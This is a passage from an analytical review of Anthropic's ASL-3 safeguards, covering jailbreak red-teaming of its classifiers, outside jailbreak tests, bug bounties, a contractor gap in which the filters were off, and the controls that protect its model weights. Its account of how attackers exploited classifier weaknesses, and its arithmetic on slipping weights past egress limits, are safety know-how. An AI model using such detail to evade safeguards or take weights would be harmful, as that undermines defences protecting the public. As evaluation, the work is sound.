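On these figures, a successful jailbreak got about 69 per cent of the detail that the unguarded model gave. This probably overstates how much detail was lost, because participants moved to the next question as soon as they passed and had no reason to improve their answers. The mean is within 0.2 points of the passing score on six of the eight questions, and exactly the passing score on question 8, so the table mostly reflects where Anthropic set the pass mark and much less how good the answers could have been. Anthropic acknowledges that early stopping is likely to explain a large part of the gap.

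On question 2, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unguarded ones, although the report describes the unguarded scores as "consistently much higher". This difference is probably because the jailbreak column includes only answers that passed, while the other column averages all the unguarded answers. The rubric also counts the details in an answer without weighting them by importance, so an answer could contain most of them but lack the one essential to a beginner, or the reverse.

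Anthropic also ran a small trial to see whether a jailbreak gives practical help. It recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology, and asked them to spend up to 16 hours writing a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans.

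The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both the group with the jailbroken model and the group with only internet search. Those last two groups did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that the jailbreak didn't help, because with eight people in each group the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The gap between the jailbroken and unguarded models is more convincing, since a difference usually has to be large to reach significance in such a small sample.

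Even that gap may have causes other than the jailbreak. The safeguarded group had technical problems with the models and the tool, and Anthropic gave it an extra day to make up for them. Anthropic checked that the tool could produce relevant answers, but difficulty using it could still have held the group back. The trial also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns that others may not cause the same loss.

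Later research showed that this warning was justified. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using graduate-level science questions. The model answered 74.2 per cent correctly without an attack, 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other. The paper concluded that attackers could probably find methods that preserved more of the model's ability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduce performance less as models become more capable, and advised developers not to rely on this reduction when arguing that a model is safe. The 2025 results may have been right about the jailbreaks and models of the time, but they are a poor basis for trusting the safeguards on more capable models.

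### The classifiers that Anthropic deployed

None of these red-team results came from the exact classifiers that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says the production classifiers were smaller than those in the public challenge and had a lower target for false positives. Both changes could make the production classifiers easier to break, because Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were more robust, and a lower false-positive target generally means letting through more doubtful content.

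The subject also differed, since the challenge used questions about chemical weapons, while the first guards on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, as Anthropic notes in its report on activating ASL-3. Results in one field may not carry over to the other, since difficulty varied widely even between questions within the bounty programme. The best-known evidence for the chemical classifiers also did not correspond to any chemical-weapons classifier in the first deployment, even though CBRN-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

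Anthropic tried to address this gap with automated tests on a release candidate, a near-final version of the production system. One test used attacks from the earlier bug bounty that had extracted at least half the detail of an answer given without safeguards. The classifiers used in the bounty blocked 93.1 per cent of these attacks, and the release candidate blocked 98.3 per cent. Another test applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions to make about 10,000 examples, and the release candidate blocked 99.7 per cent of them.

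These results suggest that better training made up for the smaller size, at least against known attacks. But the comparison favours the newer system, because participants had developed those attacks against the older one and had adjusted them to what it blocked. Nobody had yet had the chance to do the same to the release candidate. (Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about their own improved classifiers.)

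Anthropic also tested the release candidate on a wide range of biology questions. It blocked all of those from an internal trial on planning an attack, but only 64.6 per cent of the relevant questions or answers from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, and 72.3 per cent of those from a virology test called VCT. The lower rates aren't necessarily a failure, because both tests leave out the most dangerous material, and a filter aimed at a narrow set of threats should let some of the questions through. For the same reason, neither figure is strong evidence of how well the filter covers those threats, and the test that does address them is internal.

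### Fixing jailbreaks after they appear

Since some attacks will get through, the Deployment Standard also depends on how quickly Anthropic can fix a jailbreak. An earlier study, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), tested how well a defence could adapt after seeing just one successful example of each of several attack strategies. The researchers used a language model to generate 1,000 similar attacks for each strategy and trained an input filter to block them.

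The best method cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless requests increased only slightly. The study used GPT-4o and two smaller models, not Claude, and it assumed that a developer could detect harmful answers after the model had produced them.

Anthropic tried the same idea with about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming. It divided them by date, trained classifiers on variations of the earlier attacks, and tested them on the later ones. The attack success rate fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though putting it into production could take days.

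This is good evidence that Anthropic can quickly block an attack it knows about, and many variations of that attack. It is weaker evidence about entirely new methods, since many of the later prompts probably came from the same people working on the same ideas. The false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions also rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent, which Anthropic thought it could reduce by training on more harmless biology examples. The main limitation is that rapid response depends on finding the jailbreak. Someone who uses one quietly may be able to keep using it for a long time, unless monitoring picks up the conversations.

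### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Anthropic published a design that replaced the 2025 system. Cunningham and colleagues had tested the old design further and found that attackers could exploit the separation between its two classifiers, because some harmful answers look innocent without the question. They replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

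The exchange classifier was harder to break but used about 50 per cent more compute than the old pair. To reduce this, the researchers split the screening into two stages. The first classifier uses little compute and checks every exchange. It sends only suspicious ones to a second classifier, which is more accurate but uses more compute. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a closer check, not a refusal.

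In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. It reuses the activations, the numbers that the main model computes internally while it processes text. At each token t, the probe calculates

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

where ψ_t is the list of activations, W contains a learned weight for each activation, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. Because the main model has already computed the activations, this costs almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Google's open Gemma models, for which a probe takes roughly 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

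Training averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger the probe. It also gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely harmful. Many harmful exchanges begin innocently, and without this weighting the probe would learn to flag their harmless openings as well. In tests on a guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines its score with that of a separate classifier. The two make different mistakes, and together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

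The researchers tested four designs by paying red-teamers to find jailbreaks. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got the model to answer at least six of eight CBRN questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals in production traffic | Added computing cost (old system = 100) |
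|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first row is probably a better guide to the safeguards on Opus 4 at launch than the public challenge is. The older system in that row had the same pair of classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues measured its refusals on production traffic. With four of the 13 vulnerabilities, participants got answers to all eight questions at half the level of detail an unguarded model would give, after an average of 27 hours by their own account. That is well below the challenge's 50 hours, although the hours were counted differently.

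The final system performed better. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and nobody answered all eight questions at the half-detail level. But one vulnerability is too few to give a precise rate. If the final system had been as easy to break as the old one, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none about one time in eight. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate. Even this comparison is rough, because the researchers changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions between campaigns.

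The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic puts the final system's computing overhead at about 1 per cent for Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7 per cent for the January 2025 version. It also reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but most of that drop came before the new design. The older system refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic when the researchers measured it in production, so the final version cut refusals by about a third, and both rates are too low for the great majority of users to notice. The final version also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate designs.

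Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, so reviewers outside the company have examined the methods, though the raw data is still Anthropic's. In January 2026, Anthropic said that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Bounty participants also found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions for the two-stage design without a probe, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is a reason for caution about the result for the final system.

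## Tests and records of the safeguards in deployed models

Anthropic ran and graded the red-team experiments on its classifiers itself, so results from outside testers are a useful check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tries to defeat developers' safeguards as an attacker would, often working with the developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they attacked.

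### Hours to a jailbreak

The attacks became much harder. The institute tested the biological-misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Breaking the later one's took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort, and required a new method. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

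The institute does not name the two systems, so readers cannot treat the result as a test of Claude. It says the progress came after several companies added layers of protection, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and a safety-training technique from OpenAI. Two systems are weak evidence of a trend. Some equally recent models were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, and some answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

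The same system can be well defended on biology and poorly defended elsewhere. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting past a system's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. This gap makes it unlikely that models became harder to fool simply because they improved. Across models, the institute found almost no correlation between general ability and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). It attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

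The institute's findings give less support to the argument that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. It reports that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extract is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide. Anthropic wrote two months later that, in limited testing, most jailbreaks of its classifiers seemed to make the model less capable. Both could be right, because the institute looks for jailbreaks that preserve the quality of the answers, as a real attacker would have good reason to do, while a bounty participant may settle for less.

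Such a jailbreak could help a beginner. In another of the institute's studies, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). But someone with a written protocol would still have more work to do to make a weapon. In the timed comparison, the institute also measured only whether the models complied, not whether the answers were accurate or a novice could have used them.

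Seven hours is about one working day. That is a real obstacle for a person who has no skill at jailbreaking and knows no one skilled at it, but a much smaller one for a group that can recruit an expert and expects to spend months on a weapon. The institute helps developers find and fix such flaws, but it does not report whether the developers fixed these two.

### The bug bounty in operation

Anthropic also pays outsiders to keep attacking its classifiers. When it launched Claude Opus 4, it offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, paying more for attacks that worked on more questions and produced better answers. Anthropic calculated that a skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours to earn the top reward would make $520 an hour.

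The figure of $520 an hour counts only the people who succeed. In the public challenge of February 2025, participants spent about 3,700 hours and four of them answered every question. If each of the four had earned $26,000, the average across all participants would have been about $28 an hour. Experienced attackers could expect more, but most people could expect less than $520 an hour from the bounty.

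Anthropic later raised the top payment to $45,000. The *Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic published in February, is the first of a series on the dangers of its models and the protections against them. According to the report, the programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a model on which Anthropic can watch their attempts. They try to extract informative answers to eight harmful biological questions, and an automated system grades the answers.

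The programme provides better evidence than a one-week contest because the attackers have months to learn how the defences behave. But it covers only eight questions, and Anthropic can train its classifiers on the participants' attempts, so the classifiers may become better at blocking answers to these questions than to others on the same subject. All eight questions concern biology, so the programme doesn't test the defences against chemical weapons.

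In October 2026, Anthropic published results that make hours of human testing a less reassuring measure. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, the company compared an automated red-teaming system it had built with the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered the eight questions on three generations of production classifiers, for a total of 24 pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

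The gap in speed is probably smaller than it looks, since bounty participants do not work around the clock. Anthropic also compared the results question by question, so the comparison does not show that any single attack worked on all eight questions. A company that finds flaws in two days can start fixing them sooner, but attackers can automate their work too. If they get tools of similar quality, a shortage of skilled people will no longer do much to keep jailbreaks rare.

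### Finding and fixing jailbreaks

As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak since the launch. It considers such jailbreaks the most important threat, and the record was better than its forecast, which allowed for one to be available on up to one day in five.

The record has limits, because a jailbreak counts as publicly known only if an internet search for a term like "jailbreak" readily finds it. Anthropic also hires firms to watch the dark web and black markets, and those firms had found no universal jailbreak either. Anthropic concedes that the firms may have failed to get into the places where people trade them. The bounty also keeps jailbreaks out of public view, since it gives people who find one a reason to sell it to Anthropic and keep quiet. That makes everyone safer, but it also makes the lack of public jailbreaks weak evidence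 of how many people can find one.

Bounty participants and outside red-teamers found jailbreaks privately. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent by February, but admitted the repairs took longer than it had hoped. In 2025, it had said it could often adjust the classifiers in 1 to 10 days, but that responding to attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness might take weeks to months. The February report gives no actual repair times, although the fourth criterion of the Deployment Standard depends on them.

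Repair times matter a good deal. Suppose that new universal jailbreaks appear at random, with an average gap of g days, and that each takes d days to fix. The share of time in which at least one of them works is

1 − e^(−d/g)

With a gap of 50 days, this comes to about 18 per cent if repairs take 10 days, which is near the upper end of Anthropic's forecast, and about 45 per cent if they take 30 days. These numbers are only an illustration, and a jailbreak that one tester reports in confidence is much less dangerous than one posted on a public forum. But an attacker who found the same flaw independently could use it until Anthropic fixed it.

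Anthropic also largely dropped a safeguard that might have caught such a person. Its 2025 plan included offline monitoring, in which classifiers check conversations after they take place. These classifiers can be more powerful than the real-time ones because no user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic listed this monitoring among its measures for the criterion on layered defences and said it could reveal jailbreaks that people were using. By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" it because the results were not actionable enough.

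That may have been a sensible use of staff time. But the bounty relies on people reporting jailbreaks, and threat intelligence relies on people advertising them, so both could miss a jailbreak that someone keeps secret.

Anthropic's own confidence also fell. In May 2025, it thought an attacker was unlikely to find a highly effective universal jailbreak well before everyone else who was looking. In February 2026, it said it was "plausible" that an attacker would find one. It added that extensive red-teaming had found only a limited number, that most seemed to make the model less capable, and that fixing known jailbreaks might also block undiscovered ones that exploit the same weaknesses.

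### False positives, exemptions and cost

Anthropic's classifiers refuse only about one in 2,000 requests in ordinary traffic, but the rate is higher for biologists who often ask about virology, a subject most people never ask about. Anthropic lets these users apply for access without the real-time classifiers. It vets applicants manually, checking whether their organization is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its information.

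Anthropic tightened its rules for exemptions in two ways. Since November 2025, it has exempted individual employees at large organizations who can show a need, instead of the whole organization as before. It also began to ask whether an applicant's work could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. By February 2026, one large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions.

Each exemption still creates an account that someone could misuse or steal. Anthropic called this route to a weapon "overall unlikely" in 2025, but added "though not implausible" in 2026, and it expects to grant more exemptions over time. To limit the risk, it relies on vetting, security requirements for the users, and continuing checks on usage and leaked credentials. Outsiders can't judge how well these measures work, partly because Anthropic withholds some details for safety reasons.

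When Anthropic launched the safeguards, it described the extra computing they needed as "moderate", and the 2026 design reduced it to about 1 per cent. Neither estimate includes the cost of vetting users, paying bounties and hiring outside firms. In its February report, Anthropic said it had repeatedly changed the classifiers, partly to make them more robust and partly to save money. Changes made to save money could easily weaken a safeguard, but Anthropic says it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys any significant change.

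### Eleven months without filters for contractors

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors who converse with its models and rate the answers had used them without the biological classifiers. The gap began when Anthropic introduced the classifiers in May 2025 and lasted until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without the classifiers, and most of them could hold open-ended conversations.

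The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find a suspicious exchange without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated kind of weapon-maker. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026, someone planning to make a weapon could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

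The contractors greatly outnumbered the people whom Anthropic had knowingly exempted from the classifiers outside its government product.

| Users without the real-time classifiers | Number | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| One life-sciences company | Up to 10,000 exemptions | Anthropic vets the company; access for employees who need it |
| US government users of Claude Gov | No fixed limit | Secret or Top Secret clearance; isolated government networks |
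| Other exempt users | A few hundred | Anthropic vets them by hand |
| Contractors, May 2025 to April 2026 | Roughly 50,000 | Vetting by vendors, often weak; no logging of flagged conversations |

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Employees read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. This result depends on how many harmful conversations the model missed, though searching every message is much better than a spot check.

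This is the clearest evidence that Anthropic did not fully meet its standard. The sixth criterion, on trusted users, requires equal assurance, and weak screening with no logging falls far short of that. The third criterion is less clearly affected, because it covers "generally accessible systems" and the contractors' platforms were not open to everyone. Nothing suggests that Anthropic weakened the rule on purpose. It appears to have overlooked a whole group of users, so its published assurances were wrong even if it believed them.

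Anthropic wrote its February report while the gap was still open, and did not consider the contractors' platforms in it. It had rated the risk from its models in this area as very low, and in August it raised the rating for that period to low. It also said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the problem, because outsiders would probably never have found it, but it had missed the problem for eleven months. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review of these reports, but had not done so by August.

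An outside tip exposed a separate failure in April 2026. According to The Next Web, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

### Coverage in 2026

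Anthropic extended the ASL-3 protections from Claude Opus 4 to later models of similar or greater ability. By February 2026, they covered Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Smaller and older models, including Haiku 4.5, kept the weaker ASL-2 protections.

In a trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people who used Opus 4 without safeguards scored 2.53 times as high as a group with only the internet. This was below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8 times, and every plan contained critical errors. Anthropic could have tried to drop the stronger protections but kept them, saying it was still very uncertain how much real risk the model posed. In July 2026, it also gave Claude Opus 5 the same ASL-3 protections as Opus 4.8, treating the new model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons.

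Anthropic's February report covers chemical and biological weapons but has no section on radiological or nuclear ones, although the CBRN-3 threshold included them. Of the two, Anthropic gave priority to biological threats that could cause a pandemic. It argued that chemical weapons would probably require many smaller attacks to cause harm on a comparable scale, which would give the authorities time to notice. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the best evidence on the deployed classifiers still covers only some of the threats included in the threshold.

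The safeguards also had a gap for novel weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not cover everything that might help a well-resourced group design a new pathogen. Anthropic judged that its models could not yet substantially help such groups, and it worried that broader classifiers would hold back useful research in the life sciences. By June, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic still concluded that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than before. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

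Anthropic then changed the threshold, which had covered models that could "significantly help" such attackers. Under the August wording, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might already provide significant help, but said they did not meet the new definition. In October, the company's roadmap still used "significantly help" to describe the point at which it would widen its protections, so by that wording it may already be time to widen them.

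Anthropic added some protection for its strongest models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model that Anthropic released in two forms in September. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. But The Next Web reports that Anthropic also loosened the biology safeguards on a less capable public model in 2026.

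### "Highly unlikely"

Biological jailbreaks had become much harder for people to find by the end of 2025, at least on the best-defended systems. That alone does not meet the third criterion of the Deployment Standard, which requires red-teaming to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to succeed consistently.

The hours needed to find a jailbreak do not translate directly into such a probability. A lone beginner might be unable to find a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours, but a group with a skilled member probably could. To estimate the overall chance, Anthropic would need to know how many attackers of each kind there are, how long they would keep trying, and whether they could buy a jailbreak from someone else. Neither the bounty nor the institute's tests measure any of these.

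Anthropic does not ban bounty participants for trying to break its safeguards, which gives them an advantage over real attackers, whom it might ban. But a real attacker has a stronger motive than a $45,000 prize and needs only one method that keeps working. The evidence supports Anthropic's more lenient target of "significant obstacles" fairly well, but it does not show that attackers are highly unlikely to succeed. In its 2026 roadmap, Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as before, but says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

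The fact that nobody is known to have built a weapon with Claude's help is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because attacks with such weapons are rare in any case. Suppose that without any safeguards, someone would carry out a successful attack with the model's help once every 20 years on average. The probability of a year without an attack would then be about 95 per cent. If the safeguards prevented nine in ten of these attacks, it would be about 99.5 per cent. A year without an attack would therefore be almost equally likely with or without the safeguards.

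Failed attempts are more common, and Anthropic reports some of them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes notable misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The news outlet WDBO reported that the company said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. This shows that Anthropic catches some of the people who try, but it can't show how many it missed. Someone who had obtained useful answers might work in a laboratory for months before anyone noticed.

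The contractor episode makes the absence of known misuse even weaker evidence that the biological classifiers prevent it. For eleven months, roughly 50,000 people used the models without these classifiers, and Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse when it searched their conversations.

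## The security upgrades, as the company describes them

The evidence on the Security Standard comes almost entirely from Anthropic's own descriptions, first in the ASL-3 activation report of May 2025 and then in the risk reports and safety goals of 2026. This is because nobody can lawfully attack the systems that hold its model weights without the company's permission, whereas anyone with an account can attack its classifiers and time the attack.

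### What the standard requires

The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers are mainly criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and hacktivists (who break into systems for political reasons). They do not include states that target Anthropic in particular or, since the May 2025 amendment, employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

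To meet the four criteria, Anthropic must map the threats, follow recognized security frameworks, plan audits, and document how partner companies' systems will meet the same criteria. None requires a particular test result, whereas the Deployment Standard calls for red-teaming that shows attackers are unlikely to succeed. A company could have every part of a good security programme in place without knowing whether a competent criminal group could steal the model weights.

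Anthropic mapped six routes of attack. A thief would typically get in through one of the first four, use the fifth to reach more sensitive systems, and use the sixth to steal the weights. The table pairs each route with a relevant control.

| Route | Example | A control that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | Malware, a fake login page, a stolen laptop | Only approved software runs |
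| Supply chain | Tampering with a software library that Anthropic uses | Signed and reviewed code changes |
| Physical attack | Breaking into an office, coercing an employee | Office security and monitoring |
| Cloud systems | A server that someone has set up wrongly | Security review of infrastructure changes |
| Privilege escalation | An intruder with limited access gains more | Two-party approval |
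| Exfiltration | Sending the weights out over the network | Egress bandwidth limits |

### Three familiar controls and one experimental one

Anthropic's report mentions more than 100 new controls. Its announcement of the same month describes an approach that "involves" more than 100 controls, but doesn't call them new. When Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, it wrote that many of the measures were already in place. The number isn't very informative, since a minor setting and a major system can each count as one control.

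The report describes four controls in some detail. Anthropic presents two-party approval, software allowlisting and stricter handling of code changes as best practices already established at other security-conscious organizations. It calls the egress limits "a more unique, experimental control".

Access to the weights requires two-party approval. An employee who needs them must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires after a limited time. One employee's stolen login should therefore not be enough to reach the weights. The rule offers less protection if a thief takes over an employee's session after access is granted, or if a colleague approves every request out of habit. Anthropic had discussed this control in July 2023, two months before it adopted its safety framework.

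Binary allowlisting means that staff computers run only software the company has approved in advance. Anthropic claimed that this and software that watches devices for suspicious activity together block "less sophisticated malware". That modest claim is probably right. Engineers need programming tools on their laptops, and an intruder who takes over an approved tool may be able to use it to run unapproved code.

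The rules on code changes cover the repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Programmers must sign each change cryptographically, which ties it to one person's key. Some changes need additional reviews, and a named team is responsible for each critical part. These rules make it harder for an intruder to slip in a change that gives access to the weights. To save time, Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially those to less sensitive files.

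### Slowing a thief down

Egress bandwidth limits restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so even a thief who has defeated every other control would need time to copy them out under such a limit. That delay gives the company a chance to notice the unusual traffic and block it.

The time to copy the weights is their size divided by the rate:

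t = S / R

The figures below are invented. They assume 2 terabytes of weights and a thief who can transfer data at the full permitted rate. The last column assumes the thief first shrinks the weights to a quarter of their size by storing each number less precisely, which usually makes a model somewhat less capable.

| Permitted rate | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---:|---:|
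| 125 megabytes a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5.8 days |

The delay only helps if someone notices the theft before it is complete. If the company takes time D to detect and stop a transfer, the limit has to be lower than S / D. For 2 terabytes, that means below about 23 megabytes a second if detection takes a day, or 1.7 megabytes a second if it takes two weeks. A patient thief would also stay well under the limit to avoid attention, so the company needs to track how much data leaves over weeks as well as how fast it leaves.

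The calculation also depends on a thief having little legitimate traffic to hide in. This is nearly true of systems that only send out text. A million tokens a second (again an invented figure), at roughly four bytes each, is 4 megabytes a second. But Anthropic sometimes has to move the weights themselves, for instance to install a new model in a partner's data centre, and an authorized copy looks much like a stolen one. Such transfers need exceptions to the limit, and a well-informed thief would try to exploit them. Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

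In May 2025, Anthropic called its egress controls "preliminary". It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, which implies that they were not yet that low when it launched Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed only that the limits made large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". It has good reason to keep the actual rate secret, but it could probably say whether it had reached its target without helping a thief much. The company said the work also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

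### Staffing, audits and exceptions

The standard anticipates that roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees will work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2 per cent and said this fulfilled the commitment. The figure includes "security-adjacent" roles, which Anthropic did not define, so a slightly stricter count could have put it below 5 per cent. The range was only an estimate of the staff needed, and a small shortfall wouldn't have made the model weights much less secure, but the figure isn't evidence of a generous effort either.

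The audit criterion is easy to meet because it requires plans for audits, not good results. Anthropic had such plans, and it also held certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2 Type 2, an outside auditor checks over a period of months that a company's controls work as described. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Both involve outside checks, but many ordinary software companies hold them, and neither tests whether criminals could steal a file of several terabytes.

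Outside auditors had also examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls and made suggestions for improving it that Anthropic called important. A design audit is useful, but it can't show whether the finished controls work. The standard also calls for test attacks by well-known experts and an audit of a sample of controls in operation. Anthropic said it would keep hiring such experts, but no outside assessment of the overall security of its model weights is public.

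Outside reviewers have published assessments of other parts of Anthropic's case for safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns harm that Claude Opus 4.6 itself might do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR had access to non-public material for both reviews. A similar review of weight security would be more sensitive, but reviewers could publish an overall verdict and keep the details private.

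At launch, Anthropic was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Most large organizations have some of these, such as an old system that can't support a new login method. Anthropic didn't say how many it had, though two-party approval is a much weaker control with thirty exceptions than with three minor ones.

Anthropic ends the report's discussion of deployment measures by saying it believes they make it robust to misuse, as the standard requires. It ends the discussion of security by listing improvements still to come, and does not say there that it is "highly protected". Anthropic clearly meant readers to understand that it had met the requirements, since it was announcing that it had activated the standard. But it published a much thinner case for security than for deployment, which had a separate report with test results and a discussion of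 what "robust" meant.

### The weights in other companies' data centres

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI themselves, host Claude in their own data centres, where their machines process its weights. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that this arrangement breaks the standard.

The standard covers corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that a senior executive at one of these companies could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and that it is extremely hard to protect a computer from someone with that access. His account of how Anthropic's partners store the weights was an inference from the many regions where they offer Claude, and he did not claim to know what special protections Anthropic had arranged. He complained that the policy promised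 something Anthropic was not doing, though he didn't think the arrangement was especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every deployment environment, including the cloud, and that he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 insider amendment addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who was working on Anthropic's policy, also thought the amendment put this scenario out of scope. He understood "insider" to mean anyone with authorized access to the weights, including people at partner companies.

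Habryka's reading fits the text better. The policy lists "internal employees" among the attackers and defines basic and sophisticated insiders in a footnote to that phrase. Few readers would take that phrase to include an executive at Google. Even on Karnofsky's reading, a technician who can open the machine but has no authority to use the weights would presumably be in scope, so Anthropic would need good protection against physical access.

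Karnofsky is more persuasive about the danger. His main concern at this level of capability was terrorism by individuals or small groups, and a rival that secretly took Claude's weights would be unlikely to hand them to terrorists. It would also risk an enormous scandal. Habryka himself estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three companies would consider the attempt worthwhile within a year. The possible breach matters more as a sign of how far the company's reading of its own policy could drift from an outsider's.

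In the same exchange, Karnofsky wrote that to contain the threat, Anthropic needed security that "screens off most opportunistic attackers". The policy uses similar wording for the lower ASL-2 standard, which calls for a system that can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". He may have chosen his words loosely in a forum comment, but if he meant them, one of the people closest to the policy thought the threat called for less security than ASL-3 required.

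### Karnofsky's mixed assessment

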